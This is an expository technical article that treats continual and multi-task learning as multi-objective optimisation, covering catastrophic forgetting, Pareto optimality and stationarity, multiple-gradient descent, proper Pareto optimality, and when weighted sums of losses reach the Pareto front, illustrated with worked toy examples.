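# Sequential learning as multi-objective optimisation: Pareto optimality, weighted sums of losses and the common minimiser

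## Tasks, losses and the two ways of training on several tasks

Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks. In continual learning, also known as lifelong or incremental learning, the tasks arrive one after another, and the data for earlier tasks may be gone by the time later ones arrive. In both cases, the model uses a single set of adjustable numbers for every task, and the values that are best for one task may be poor for another. Training on several tasks is therefore an optimisation problem with one objective per task.

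### Parameters, losses and minimisers

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, written together as θ. A large language model has billions of them. A model that outputs the same number θ for every input has only one, and it is enough to illustrate most of the definitions.

A task comes with a set of examples, each pairing an input with a desired output. The task loss is the model's average error on those examples, as a function of the parameters. Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu (2026), in *PMF-CL*, a paper on continual learning for tasks that conflict, write it as

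Lₜ(θ) = (1/nₜ) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where nₜ is the number of examples in task t, f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output on input xᵢ, yᵢ is the desired output, and ℓ is the error on a single example. Suppose every example in task 1 asks for the output 1, every example in task 2 asks for the output 3, and ℓ is the squared difference. For the toy model, L₁(θ) = (θ − 1)² and L₂(θ) = (θ − 3)².

A minimiser of a loss is a parameter setting at which the loss is lowest. Task 1 has its minimiser at θ = 1 and task 2 at θ = 3. Both losses are zero at their minimisers, but the lowest loss can also be above zero. If half of task 1's examples had a target of 0 and the other half a target of 2, its loss would be (θ − 1)² + 1. The minimiser would still be θ = 1, but the lowest loss would be 1.

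Gradient descent is the usual way to look for a minimiser. It computes the slope of the loss at the current parameters, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. On task 2, starting from θ = 1 with a step size of 0.25, θ moves to 2, 2.5, then 2.75, and approaches 3. Large models use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at each step.

Whether gradient descent finds the lowest point depends on the shape of the loss. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. The function (θ − 1)² is convex, but (θ² − 1)² is not, because it has two minima, at θ = −1 and θ = 1, with a hump of height 1 between them. Linear regression with squared error has a convex loss. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so results proved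 for linear models do not automatically apply to networks.

### Joint training and sequential training

Joint training uses the data from all tasks at the same time. Sequential training runs gradient descent on the first task's loss, then starts from the resulting parameters and runs gradient descent on the second task's loss, and so on. Sequential training is called naive when only the current parameters carry over from one task to the next.

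*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of naive sequential training. A company wants a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car that will work in several countries, but it can drive the car in only one country at a time. It trains the detector in the first country until it performs well, then ships the car to the next and trains again. Joint training would need recordings from every country in one place, which is often impractical because it takes too much storage or computation, or because privacy rules forbid keeping the data. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (Hess, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers commonly use joint training as the upper reference point for a continual learner's performance and naive sequential training as the lower one.

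In the toy model, naive sequential training on task 1 and then task 2 ends at θ = 3. The loss on task 2 is then zero, but the loss on task 1 has risen to 4 from zero after training on task 1. Reversing the order gives θ = 1 and swaps the final losses, so for tasks like these the model ends up suited to the last task it was trained on.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The same thing happens in neural networks, and it can be abrupt. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the standard early demonstration, an experiment that McCloskey and Cohen published in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it had learned them thoroughly, then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more trials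 they were down to 1%, and by 15 trials the network could not answer any of the old problems. People also forget old material when they learn new material that resembles it. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, subjects who had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives forgot those pairs only gradually as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

French explains the collapse using the space of all parameter settings. Learning the first set of patterns means finding a point in that space that works for them. Learning the second set moves the network to another point, and the training procedure does not test whether that point still works for the first set. Even a small move can badly disrupt old learning, because the loss can change sharply between nearby points. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) attributes the interference to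 shared parameters, since tasks that used separate parameters could not interfere with each other.

Modern models still have this problem. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with two million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one.

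Sequential training does not always cause catastrophic forgetting, though, and the amount of forgetting varies a great deal. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, studied the training that language models receive after pretraining and found low-to-moderate forgetting when that training started from a base model. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in large pretrained robot-control models that learned tasks one after another by reinforcement learning, with no special protection for the old tasks. It attributes this to the combination of the large pretrained model, the type of reinforcement learning, and an update method that trains only a small number of added parameters.

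A network may retain some of what it learned about an old task even when its score on that task collapses. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French describes, measured how long a network took to relearn the old material and found that networks that seemed to have lost everything could often recover it very quickly. Later work found that some forgetting is more severe.

### Keeping old skills and learning new ones

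A continual learner aims both to do well on the new task and to stay good at the old ones. In *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, Peng and Vidal (2025) illustrate the conflict between these goals with two extreme cases. Leaving the model unchanged preserves its old skills but may teach it nothing, while training on the new data until the loss stops falling masters the new task but may ruin performance on the old ones. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma, where stability means retaining old skills and plasticity means being able to learn new ones.

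The two goals may not always conflict. Marek and colleagues trained small language models further on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text they had generated themselves. A model with ample spare capacity improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per parameter had little spare capacity, and could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. So at least part of the conflict comes from the particular model and tasks, and a good account of sequential training should explain when it arises.

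### Forgetting and excess loss

Forgetting and excess loss both measure how badly a model is doing on an old task. Forgetting is how much the task's loss has risen since the model learned the task. Excess loss is the task's current loss minus the lowest loss the model could reach on that task alone.

Take a task whose best possible loss is 0.1. The model learns it to a loss of 0.2, moves on to other tasks, and later stands at 0.5. Forgetting is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Excess loss is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The difference of 0.1 is the part of the task that the model never learned in the first place. In general,

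excess loss now = forgetting + excess loss when the task was learned

and the two measures agree only if the model reached its best possible loss on the task before moving on.

A model that barely learns a task has little to forget, so it can show almost no forgetting but a large excess loss. Unlike excess loss, forgetting can also be negative, which happens when later training lowers the loss on an earlier task. If the loss in the example had fallen from 0.2 to 0.15, forgetting would be −0.05 and excess loss 0.05.

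Papers use "forgetting" for both. Peng and Vidal take the current squared error on each earlier task, subtract the squared error just after learning that task, and average the results, which is forgetting in the sense used here. Nair and colleagues define a task's "degree of forgetting" as its loss minus the lowest achievable loss, which is excess loss. Evron and colleagues define forgetting as the average loss on the tasks seen so far, with nothing subtracted. This equals the average excess loss under their assumption that one set of parameters fits every task perfectly, which makes the lowest achievable loss zero. In the example above, the three definitions would give 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

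Experimental papers often use accuracy instead of loss. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* measures the drop from the best accuracy reached on a task to the accuracy at the end of training. Harmon counts the questions that the model answered correctly before the new training and incorrectly after it. This count can show forgetting that doesn't appear in average accuracy, since a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has the same accuracy as before.

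### Joint training as a weighted sum

The simplest way to train jointly is to pour all the data into one pool and minimise the average error over the pool. For two tasks with n₁ and n₂ examples, the total error is n₁L₁(θ) + n₂L₂(θ), because each task loss is already an average over its own examples. Dividing by the total number of examples gives

pooled loss = [n₁/(n₁ + n₂)] L₁(θ) + [n₂/(n₁ + n₂)] L₂(θ)

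Training on pooled data minimises a weighted sum of the task losses, each weighted in proportion to the size of its dataset. With 900 examples of task 1 and 100 of task 2, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Nair and colleagues prove the result for any number of tasks.

These weights matter a good deal when the tasks disagree. In the toy model, the pooled loss is 0.9(θ − 1)² + 0.1(θ − 3)². Its minimiser is θ = 1.2, where the loss is 0.04 on task 1 and 3.24 on task 2. If the pool included each example of task 2 nine times, the tasks would be unchanged but the weights would be equal, the minimiser would be θ = 2, and each task would have a loss of 1. Some descriptions of joint training use the plain average of the task losses, which weights the tasks equally and so matches pooling only if the datasets are the same size.

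Joint training therefore already makes a trade-off between tasks, even if only the amount of data collected for each task determines it. Sener and Koltun (2018) point out in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* that if one solution is better on the first task and another is better on the second, no one can rank them without deciding how much each task matters. Without deciding that, we can still rule out any solution if another does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The solutions that remain are called Pareto-optimal.

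### From multi-task learning to several objectives

Peng and Vidal trace the idea of learning something new while disturbing old responses as little as possible to a training rule that Widrow and Hoff proposed for a single-layer network in 1960. Multi-task learning took shape in the 1990s. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1993) presented the approach under that name, and a longer article with the same title (Caruana, 1997) tested it on several problems. In one, a network learned to steer from simulated road images. Training it at the same time on eight related tasks, such as locating the edges of the road, made its steering error about 16% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone.

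Caruana used the extra tasks to help the model learn the main one. Where tasks competed, he usually advised optimising one at a time and letting performance on the others degrade, so the balance between them was secondary. The 1997 article also compared learning tasks in parallel with learning them in sequence, and noted that in a sequence, what the model learns from a later task cannot help it learn an earlier one.

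Sener and Koltun replaced the single weighted sum with a list of losses, one per task, and made Pareto optimality the goal. They argued that a weighted sum makes sense only when some parameter setting works well for all the tasks, which they thought rare. The mathematics of optimising several objectives already existed, and they made one of its gradient methods practical for large networks. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a 2019 extension that computes several Pareto-optimal solutions instead of one.

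Later papers applied the same view to sequential training. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, connected continual learning to multi-task learning under the assumption that the tasks have a common minimiser, a single parameter setting that is best for every task. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Online Continual Learning by Modeling Previous Task Interrelations* (2024) used Pareto optimisation on the earlier tasks in replay methods, which mix old examples into the new training data. Nair and colleagues dropped the assumption of a common minimiser and asked what a sequential learner must remember to reach the same trade-off as joint training.

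This leaves several questions. If joint training minimises a weighted sum, can it reach every Pareto-optimal setting by changing the weights, and is the answer the same for neural networks as for convex losses? When do tasks have a common minimiser, and does naive sequential training find it if they do? If the tasks conflict, how much must a learner retain from earlier tasks to match joint training, and how close do real networks come? Since joint training involves a choice of weights, is it the right benchmark for a sequential learner?

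## What Pareto optimality means for a set of task losses

The economist Vilfredo Pareto used the idea now named after him to judge how a society divides its resources. *Computing the Pareto Front by Polynomial Elimination* (Van Rooij, Vermeersch and colleagues, 2026) notes that another economist, Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, had the idea first. A division is efficient if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. For a model trained on several tasks, the tasks replace the people, and a lower loss replaces being better off.

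### Dominance, the Pareto set and the Pareto front

A parameter setting θ′ dominates a setting θ if it is no worse on any task and better on at least one:

Lₜ(θ′) ≤ Lₜ(θ) for every task t, and Lₛ(θ′) < Lₛ(θ) for at least one task s.

A setting is Pareto-optimal if no other setting dominates it. The Pareto set contains all the Pareto-optimal settings, and the Pareto front contains the loss vectors they produce. For a network with a billion parameters and two tasks, the Pareto set lies in a billion-dimensional space, while the front lies in a plane with one loss on each axis.

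In the earlier one-parameter model, if the target output is 0 for task 1 and 2 for task 2, the losses are the parabolas L₁(θ) = θ² and L₂(θ) = (θ − 2)². Glasmachers (2018), in *Challenges of Convex Quadratic Bi-objective Benchmark Problems*, traces this kind of pair to Schaffer and thinks it is probably the earliest quadratic test problem with two objectives.

| θ | L₁ | L₂ | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
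| −1 | 1 | 9 | No: θ = 0 is better on both |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | No: θ = 2 is better on both |

The Pareto set is the interval from 0 to 2. Below 0, moving up to 0 lowers both losses, and above 2, moving down to 2 does the same. Inside the interval, any move to the right raises L₁ and any move to the left raises L₂, so nothing dominates these points. On the interval √L₁ = θ and √L₂ = 2 − θ, so the front is the curve

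√L₁ + √L₂ = 2

running from (0, 4) to (4, 0) and sagging towards the origin.

With more parameters, the Pareto set of two quadratic losses still connects their minimisers. Glasmachers shows that the set is a straight segment if the losses have the same curvature. If the curvatures differ, it is usually a bent path.

Whether one setting dominates another depends only on which has the lower loss on each task, not on the size of the difference. If we measured the absolute error instead of its square, the losses would be |θ| and |θ − 2|. The Pareto set would still be the interval from 0 to 2, but the front would become the straight line L₁ + L₂ = 2. The shape of the front does matter for weighted sums.

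Nair and colleagues point out that losses and excess losses differ by a constant for each task, so they have the same Pareto-optimal settings. Comparing learners by forgetting is less reliable, because a learner can forget little simply by having barely learned the task.

### Where naive sequential training ends

If naive sequential training runs to convergence on task 1 and then on task 2, it takes the model to θ = 0 and then to θ = 2, where the losses are (4, 0). This point is Pareto-optimal because every other value of θ gives a higher loss on task 2, although no other point in the Pareto set has a higher loss on task 1.

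The argument works for any number of tasks. If the last task has a single minimiser, no other point can dominate it, however large its losses on the earlier tasks. If the target output for task 1 were −100, training on task 2 would still end at θ = 2, which would be Pareto-optimal despite a loss of 10,404 on task 1. With the original task 1, a learner that never trained on task 2 would also be at a Pareto-optimal point, since θ = 0 is at the other end of the Pareto set.

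Pareto optimality alone therefore does not rule out severe forgetting. Nair and colleagues describe Pareto-optimal solutions as ones that "minimally forget the previous tasks in the Pareto sense", and θ = 2 fits this description. Their own method aims to match joint training, which is a stricter goal than Pareto optimality.

Naive sequential training can also end at a dominated point, if the last task has many minimisers. Give the model two parameters, a and b, and let the losses be

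L₁ = a² + 3b² and L₂ = (a + b − 2)².

Task 1 has its minimiser at (0, 0), while task 2 has a line of minimisers where a + b = 2. The slope of L₂ is the same in both parameters, so gradient descent from (0, 0) raises a and b equally and stops at (1, 1), with losses (4, 0). The setting (1.5, 0.5) dominates this endpoint because its losses are (3, 0). Training on task 2 stopped at the point on the line nearest to (0, 0), which is not necessarily the best one for task 1. The avoidable loss on task 1 can be even larger if the tasks share a minimiser, because that minimiser dominates any endpoint that is worse on task 1.

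The point (1, 1) does meet the looser standard of weak Pareto optimality, which requires only that no other setting be strictly better on every task. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) gives this definition alongside the ordinary one. The loss on task 2 is zero at (1, 1) and cannot be lower, so no setting is better on both tasks. For the same reason, any minimiser of any single task is weakly Pareto-optimal. Naive sequential training that finds the lowest loss on its last task therefore always ends at a weakly Pareto-optimal point, but this guarantee is very weak.

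### Pareto stationarity

Checking whether a setting is Pareto-optimal means comparing it with every other setting. Gradients give a test that uses only the current one. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists its slope in each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A setting θ is Pareto-stationary if there are non-negative weights α₁, …, α_T that add up to 1 and make the gradients cancel:

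α₁∇L₁(θ) + … + α_T∇L_T(θ) = 0

A sum with weights like these is called a convex combination. For the two parabolas, the gradients are 2θ and 2(θ − 2). At θ = 1.5 they are 3 and −1, and the weights ¼ and ¾ make their weighted sum zero. At θ = 3 they are 6 and 2, which are both positive, so no convex combination of them is zero. The Pareto-stationary points are again the interval from 0 to 2. The endpoint θ = 2 is included because the gradient of task 2 is zero there, so putting all the weight on task 2 makes the sum zero.

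The condition is useful because it holds exactly when no direction is downhill for every task. If the weighted gradients sum to zero, the weighted slopes along any direction also sum to zero, so they cannot all be negative. For the converse, *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) takes the shortest convex combination of the gradients, g. Each task's gradient must have an inner product with g of at least ‖g‖², because otherwise mixing a little more of that gradient into g would give a shorter combination. So if g is not zero, a small step along −g lowers every loss.

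### Multiple-gradient descent

The second half of the proof is also an algorithm. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, proposed it as an extension of ordinary gradient descent. At each step it

1. computes the gradient of each task's loss,
2. finds the shortest convex combination g of those gradients,
3. stops if g is zero, and otherwise takes a small step along −g.

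For two tasks with gradients g₁ and g₂, Sener and Koltun give the weight on task 1 as

α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

cut off at 0 and 1 if it falls outside that range.

Suppose g₁ = (4, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1), so the gradients have opposite signs in the first parameter. A step against their plain average, (1.5, 1), lowers the loss on task 1 but raises the loss on task 2, since (1.5, 1)·(−1, 1) = −0.5. The formula gives α = 5/25 = 0.2, and the combination is 0.2 × (4, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (0, 1). A step against (0, 1) leaves the first parameter unchanged and lowers both losses at the same rate.

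The method needs a gradient for every task, and in a neural network each one takes its own backward pass. Sener and Koltun reduced this to a single pass by using the gradients at the output of the layers shared by all tasks, which replaces the length of g with an upper bound on it. Researchers are still working on versions for the noisy gradients from small batches, such as the one in *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026).

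Multiple-gradient descent cannot undo forgetting that has already happened. If it starts on the two parabolas at θ = 2, where naive sequential training ended, it does not move, because any step that helps task 1 hurts task 2. It also does not move from θ = 0, the point reached after training on task 1, so it never learns task 2. From θ = 3 it moves to 2, and from θ = −1 it moves to 0. The starting point decides which trade-off it reaches, and the method takes no account of how much anyone thinks each task matters. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019) ran Sener and Koltun's version ten times on a synthetic problem, and every run ended near the middle of the front. They designed their own method so that a user could choose other parts of the front.

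A continual learner needs the gradients of old tasks but may no longer have their data. In *Elastic Multi-Gradient Descent for Parallel Continual Learning*, Lyu, Feng and colleagues (2024) keep a small store of old examples to compute these gradients. They study tasks that can start at any time and overlap, and look for steps that worsen none of the losses used in training. But they use a single loss for all the finished tasks, computed on the stored examples, so a step can lower that loss and still make the model worse at one of the old tasks.

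### Stationary, locally optimal and Pareto-optimal points

Désidéri proved that multiple-gradient descent converges to a Pareto-stationary point. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary if the losses are smooth, but a Pareto-stationary point may not be Pareto-optimal when a loss is not convex. Ma, Du and Matusik (2020), in *Efficient Continuous Pareto Exploration in Multi-Task Learning*, also define an intermediate condition, in which a point is locally Pareto-optimal if no point in some neighbourhood of it dominates it.

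All three notions agree for the two parabolas. They differ if we keep L₂ = (θ − 2)² but replace L₁ with (θ² − 1)², which has minima of zero at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0.

- From θ = 1 to θ = 2 every point is Pareto-optimal.
- From θ = −1 up to but not including 0, every point is locally Pareto-optimal. A small step right climbs the hump and a small step left moves away from task 2's target. But θ = 1 dominates all of these points, with losses of 0 and 1.
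- At θ = 0 the point is only Pareto-stationary. The gradient of L₁ is zero at the top of the hump, so the test accepts it, although a small step to the right lowers both losses.

Multiple-gradient descent with small steps from θ = −2 would settle at θ = −1, with losses of 0 and 9, and never reach θ = 1 on the far side of the hump. Ordinary gradient descent on one loss can get stuck in the same way.

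Papers sometimes confuse Pareto stationarity with Pareto optimality. Sener and Koltun write in their introduction that the method provably converges to a point on the Pareto set, which is more than Désidéri proved. Lin and colleagues describe the points where the method stops as those with no neighbour that is better on every task, but the top of the hump is a counterexample. The confusion is mostly harmless for convex losses, since every Pareto-stationary point is then at least weakly Pareto-optimal. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so a network reported as "Pareto-optimal" is often only a point where a gradient method stopped.

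### Proper Pareto optimality

At θ = 2 any improvement on task 1 makes task 2 worse, but the price is tiny. Stepping back to θ = 1.9 raises the loss on task 2 from 0 to 0.01 and lowers the loss on task 1 from 4 to 3.61. That is a saving of 0.39 at a cost of 0.01, or 39 to 1. Smaller steps get an even better rate. A step back of size ε saves 4ε − ε² on task 1 and costs ε² on task 2, so the ratio is

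(4ε − ε²)/ε² = 4/ε − 1

which is 399 for a step of 0.01 and grows without limit as ε shrinks.

Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, proposed excluding points like this one. In terms of losses, a Pareto-optimal setting θ is properly Pareto-optimal if there is a finite number M such that, whenever another setting θ′ is better on some task i, there is a task j on which θ′ is worse and

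[Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(θ′)] / [Lⱼ(θ′) − Lⱼ(θ)] ≤ M

Proper Pareto optimality therefore requires every gain on one task to come with a loss on some other task that is not negligible relative to the gain. No M satisfies this condition at θ = 2, so the endpoint of naive sequential training is Pareto-optimal but not properly Pareto-optimal. The same is true of θ = 0, with the tasks swapped, but every point strictly between 0 and 2 is properly Pareto-optimal.

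Kuhn and Tucker had already tried to exclude such points. Their example was a solution where one objective could improve in proportion to the size of a step while the other got worse only in proportion to the square of the step size, as at θ = 2. Geoffrion showed that their definition, which relied on slopes, failed to exclude some of these points. If a step of size x gains x² on one objective and loses x³ on the other, both slopes are zero at the start, so the definition does not exclude the point, even though the ratio of gain to loss is 1/x, which grows without bound as x shrinks.

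The fault at θ = 2 is typical of sequential training. The slope of a smooth loss is zero at its minimiser, so a small step away barely raises that loss. If an earlier task's loss still has a slope there, the same step can lower it by much more. So with two tasks and smooth losses, a learner that trains to convergence on the second will end at a point that is not properly Pareto-optimal, unless that point is also stationary for the first task. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp (2026), in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making*, observe the same pattern in engineering problems, where the most lopsided trade-offs often occur near the minimiser of a single objective.

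Geoffrion's condition does very little to prevent forgetting, though. It allows M to be any finite number, and for the parabolas the value needed at a point θ near 2 is θ/(2 − θ), which is 19 at θ = 1.9 and 199 at θ = 1.99. A learner can therefore come arbitrarily close to the excluded endpoint. Geoffrion himself called the restriction slight and noted that for convex losses, under mild conditions, the outcome at any excluded point is a limit of outcomes at properly Pareto-optimal points.

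Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp tighten the condition by choosing the largest acceptable M in advance. A limit of 10 would narrow the interval for the parabolas to roughly 0.18 to 1.82. At the upper end the losses are about 3.31 and 0.03, so most of the forgetting remains. Only a limit close to 1 would force the model towards the middle, and choosing such a limit is already a judgement about how much each task matters.

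The condition also depends on how we measure error. With absolute errors, stepping back from θ = 2 by 0.1 lowers the error on task 1 by 0.1 and raises it on task 2 by the same amount. The endpoint is therefore properly Pareto-optimal with M = 1, even though the model and the amount of forgetting in its outputs have not changed. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1 before they apply their limit. This removes differences in units but not differences like that between an error and its square.

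### What the concept leaves out

Dominance ranks few pairs of models. It cannot order any two points of the Pareto set with different losses, so for the parabolas it does not rank θ = 1 against θ = 2. Dominance also tends to become rarer as the number of tasks grows. If two models' losses were independent random draws, one model would dominate the other half the time with two tasks, but only one time in 512 with ten. Real losses are usually correlated, since a stronger model tends to be better at many things, so dominance is more common than this. The stronger model still fails to dominate if the weaker one has a lower loss on even one task.

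A dominated model can be a more sensible choice than a Pareto-optimal one. Suppose the parabolas have a second parameter φ that raises both losses whenever it is nonzero, so that L₁ = θ² + φ² and L₂ = (θ − 2)² + φ². The setting θ = 1, φ = 0.1 has a loss of 1.01 on each task, and setting φ to zero dominates it. Most people who cared about both tasks would still prefer it to the Pareto-optimal setting θ = 2, φ = 0, which has losses of 4 and 0. Being on the front is a good reason to prefer a model to those it dominates, but not to any others.

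Pareto optimality also does not identify a fair trade-off. An economy in which one person owns everything can be Pareto-efficient, and θ = 2 is likewise Pareto optimal even though it favours task 2 entirely. Both losses equal 1 at θ = 1, but treating this point as the fair compromise assumes that the losses have comparable units. If task 2's errors were measured in units that made its loss 100 times larger, the Pareto set would not change, but the losses would be equal at θ ≈ 1.82.

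There is also no way to verify Pareto optimality for a large network. When the objectives are polynomials, van Rooij and colleagues can compute an exact equation for a curve or surface that contains the front. For the parabolas, the equation would be (L₁ − L₂)² − 8(L₁ + L₂) + 16 = 0, and its curve also includes dominated points such as (9, 1). They call a problem with ten variables challenging, whereas networks have millions or billions of parameters. Ruling out dominance would mean searching all possible settings of those parameters.

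Ma and colleagues note that trained networks rarely pass even the local test of being truly Pareto-stationary, because people stop training early to avoid overfitting. The losses that matter are usually average errors over all the data a task could produce, which nobody can observe. Wegel, Kovačević and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* that the true front therefore has to be estimated from samples, and that there has been little work on how good the estimates are.

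Experimenters can compare the models they manage to train. If one model dominates another on the same data, the dominated model is not Pareto-optimal for that data, but repeated failures to beat a model don't prove that it is Pareto-optimal. The best loss pairs from many runs give an empirical trade-off curve, and the true front for the same data is at least as good as that curve everywhere. If a new method beats the curve, the earlier methods had not reached the front, which has not changed.

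## When a weighted sum of losses can reach every Pareto-optimal point

Joint training minimises a weighted sum of the task losses. Changing the weights moves the minimiser, so an obvious way to map the trade-offs between tasks is to train many times with different weights. *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications* (Miettinen, 1994) cites presentations of this method by Gass and Saaty in 1955 and Zadeh in 1963.

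For any losses, minimising a weighted sum gives a Pareto-optimal point as long as every weight is positive. The converse, that every Pareto-optimal point minimises some weighted sum, can fail badly when the losses are not convex.

### Positive weights always give a Pareto-optimal point

Let the weights w₁, …, w_T all be positive, and let θ* be a setting that minimises

w₁L₁(θ) + … + w_T L_T(θ)

If another setting θ′ dominated θ*, no term of the sum would be larger at θ′ and at least one would be smaller. The sum would then be lower at θ′, which is impossible because θ* minimises it.

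This proof does not assume convexity or smoothness, so it applies to neural networks. A global minimiser of the pooled loss is Pareto-optimal whatever the sizes of the datasets. Miettinen warns that, in practice, standard optimisation routines find only local minima. If θ* is a local minimiser of the sum, the same argument, restricted to a neighbourhood of θ*, shows that θ* is locally Pareto-optimal.

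The proof fails if a weight is zero. If θ′ is better than θ* only on the task with zero weight, the two sums are equal and there is no contradiction. Grasmair (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimisation, a Primer*, gives an extreme case in which one loss is constant and has all the weight, so every setting minimises the sum, however bad it is for the other task.

The last stage of naive sequential training minimises a weighted sum of this kind, with all the weight on the last task. In the earlier example with L₁ = a² + 3b² and L₂ = (a + b − 2)², every point on the line a + b = 2 minimises L₂, and training stopped at the dominated point (1, 1). With any positive weight on L₁, the sum has a single minimiser. As that weight shrinks towards zero, the minimiser approaches (1.5, 0.5), the best point on the line for task 1.

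If some weights are zero, a minimiser of the weighted sum is still at least weakly Pareto-optimal, and it is Pareto-optimal if it is the only minimiser. Miettinen proves both results.

### Convex losses: every Pareto-optimal point minimises some weighted sum

Suppose that every task loss is convex and that the set of allowed parameter settings is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Then every Pareto-optimal θ* minimises a weighted sum of the losses, for some non-negative weights that add up to 1. Without such a condition, some Pareto-optimal points may not minimise any weighted sum.

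The proof uses the supporting hyperplane theorem, which is covered in Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*. Under this theorem, every boundary point of a convex set lies on a flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) with the whole set on one side of it. The proof has five steps.

1. Let A be the set of all loss vectors that some setting achieves, together with every vector that is worse. A vector z is in A if some θ has Lₜ(θ) ≤ zₜ for every task t.
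2. A is convex. Take z in A because of θ, and z′ in A because of θ′. For any λ between 0 and 1, convexity of the losses gives Lₜ(λθ + (1 − λ)θ′) ≤ λLₜ(θ) + (1 − λ)Lₜ(θ′) ≤ λzₜ + (1 − λ)z′ₜ. The mixed setting therefore puts the mixed vector in A.
3. The loss vector of θ* is on the boundary of A. If it were in the interior, we could subtract a little from every loss and stay in A, so some setting would be better than θ* on every task.
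4. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, there are numbers w₁, …, w_T, not all zero, with Σ wₜzₜ ≥ Σ wₜLₜ(θ*) for every z in A. None of them can be negative. If wₜ were negative, raising zₜ without limit would stay inside A and push the left side below any bound.
5. The loss vector of every setting θ is in A, so Σ wₜLₜ(θ) ≥ Σ wₜLₜ(θ*). Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to 1.

When the losses are also differentiable and the parameters are unrestricted, Grasmair gives a shorter proof. A Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary, so some convex combination of the task gradients is zero there. That combination is the gradient of the weighted sum of losses with the same weights. The weighted sum is convex, so the point is a global minimum of it, and these are the weights to train with. For the parabolas θ² and (θ − 2)², weights of w and 1 − w give a minimiser at θ = 2(1 − w).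 The minimiser is θ = 1.5 when the weights are ¼ and ¾, which are also the weights that make the gradients cancel at that point.

A point can minimise a weighted sum without being the only minimiser, which limits the theorem's practical use. With the absolute errors |θ| and |θ − 2|, equal weights give a minimum sum of 2 everywhere from θ = 0 to θ = 2, and any unequal weights put the minimum at one of the two ends. Every point in between is therefore reachable, but no choice of weights makes it the only minimiser. If the losses are strictly convex, meaning that their graphs have no straight stretches, each choice of weights has at most one minimiser.

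Convex losses are sufficient but not necessary, because steps 3 to 5 need only that A is convex. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) gives this condition for the theorem. If we replace θ by φ³ in the parabolas, the second loss becomes (φ³ − 2)², which is not convex in φ. The model can still produce the same pairs of losses, so weighted sums still reach the whole front. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) relies on this kind of hidden convexity. One of its examples is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The objectives are generally not convex in the policy, but they are convex in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action.

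### Positive weights and proper Pareto optimality

The theorem has to allow zero weights because, for the parabolas, θ = 2 minimises only the weighted sum that gives task 1 zero weight. This endpoint is Pareto-optimal but not properly Pareto-optimal, since a small step towards task 1's minimum lowers the loss on task 1 and raises the loss on task 2 by a negligible amount in comparison.

Geoffrion proved that, for any losses, a minimiser of a weighted sum with all weights positive is properly Pareto-optimal. Geoffrion also proved the converse for convex losses and a convex parameter set, where every properly Pareto-optimal point minimises such a sum.

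For two tasks, the first half takes one line. Suppose that moving away from the minimiser gains G on task 1 and costs C on task 2. The weighted sum cannot fall, so w₁G ≤ w₂C, and the ratio of gain to cost is at most w₂/w₁. With T tasks, the weighted gain on one task cannot exceed the total weighted cost on the other T − 1, so at least one of them must bear its share. Miettinen gives the resulting bound on the ratio as

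M = (T − 1) · max wⱼ/wᵢ

where the maximum is over all pairs of tasks. For the parabolas at θ = 1.9, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95 and the bound is 19, exactly the limit that this point needs.

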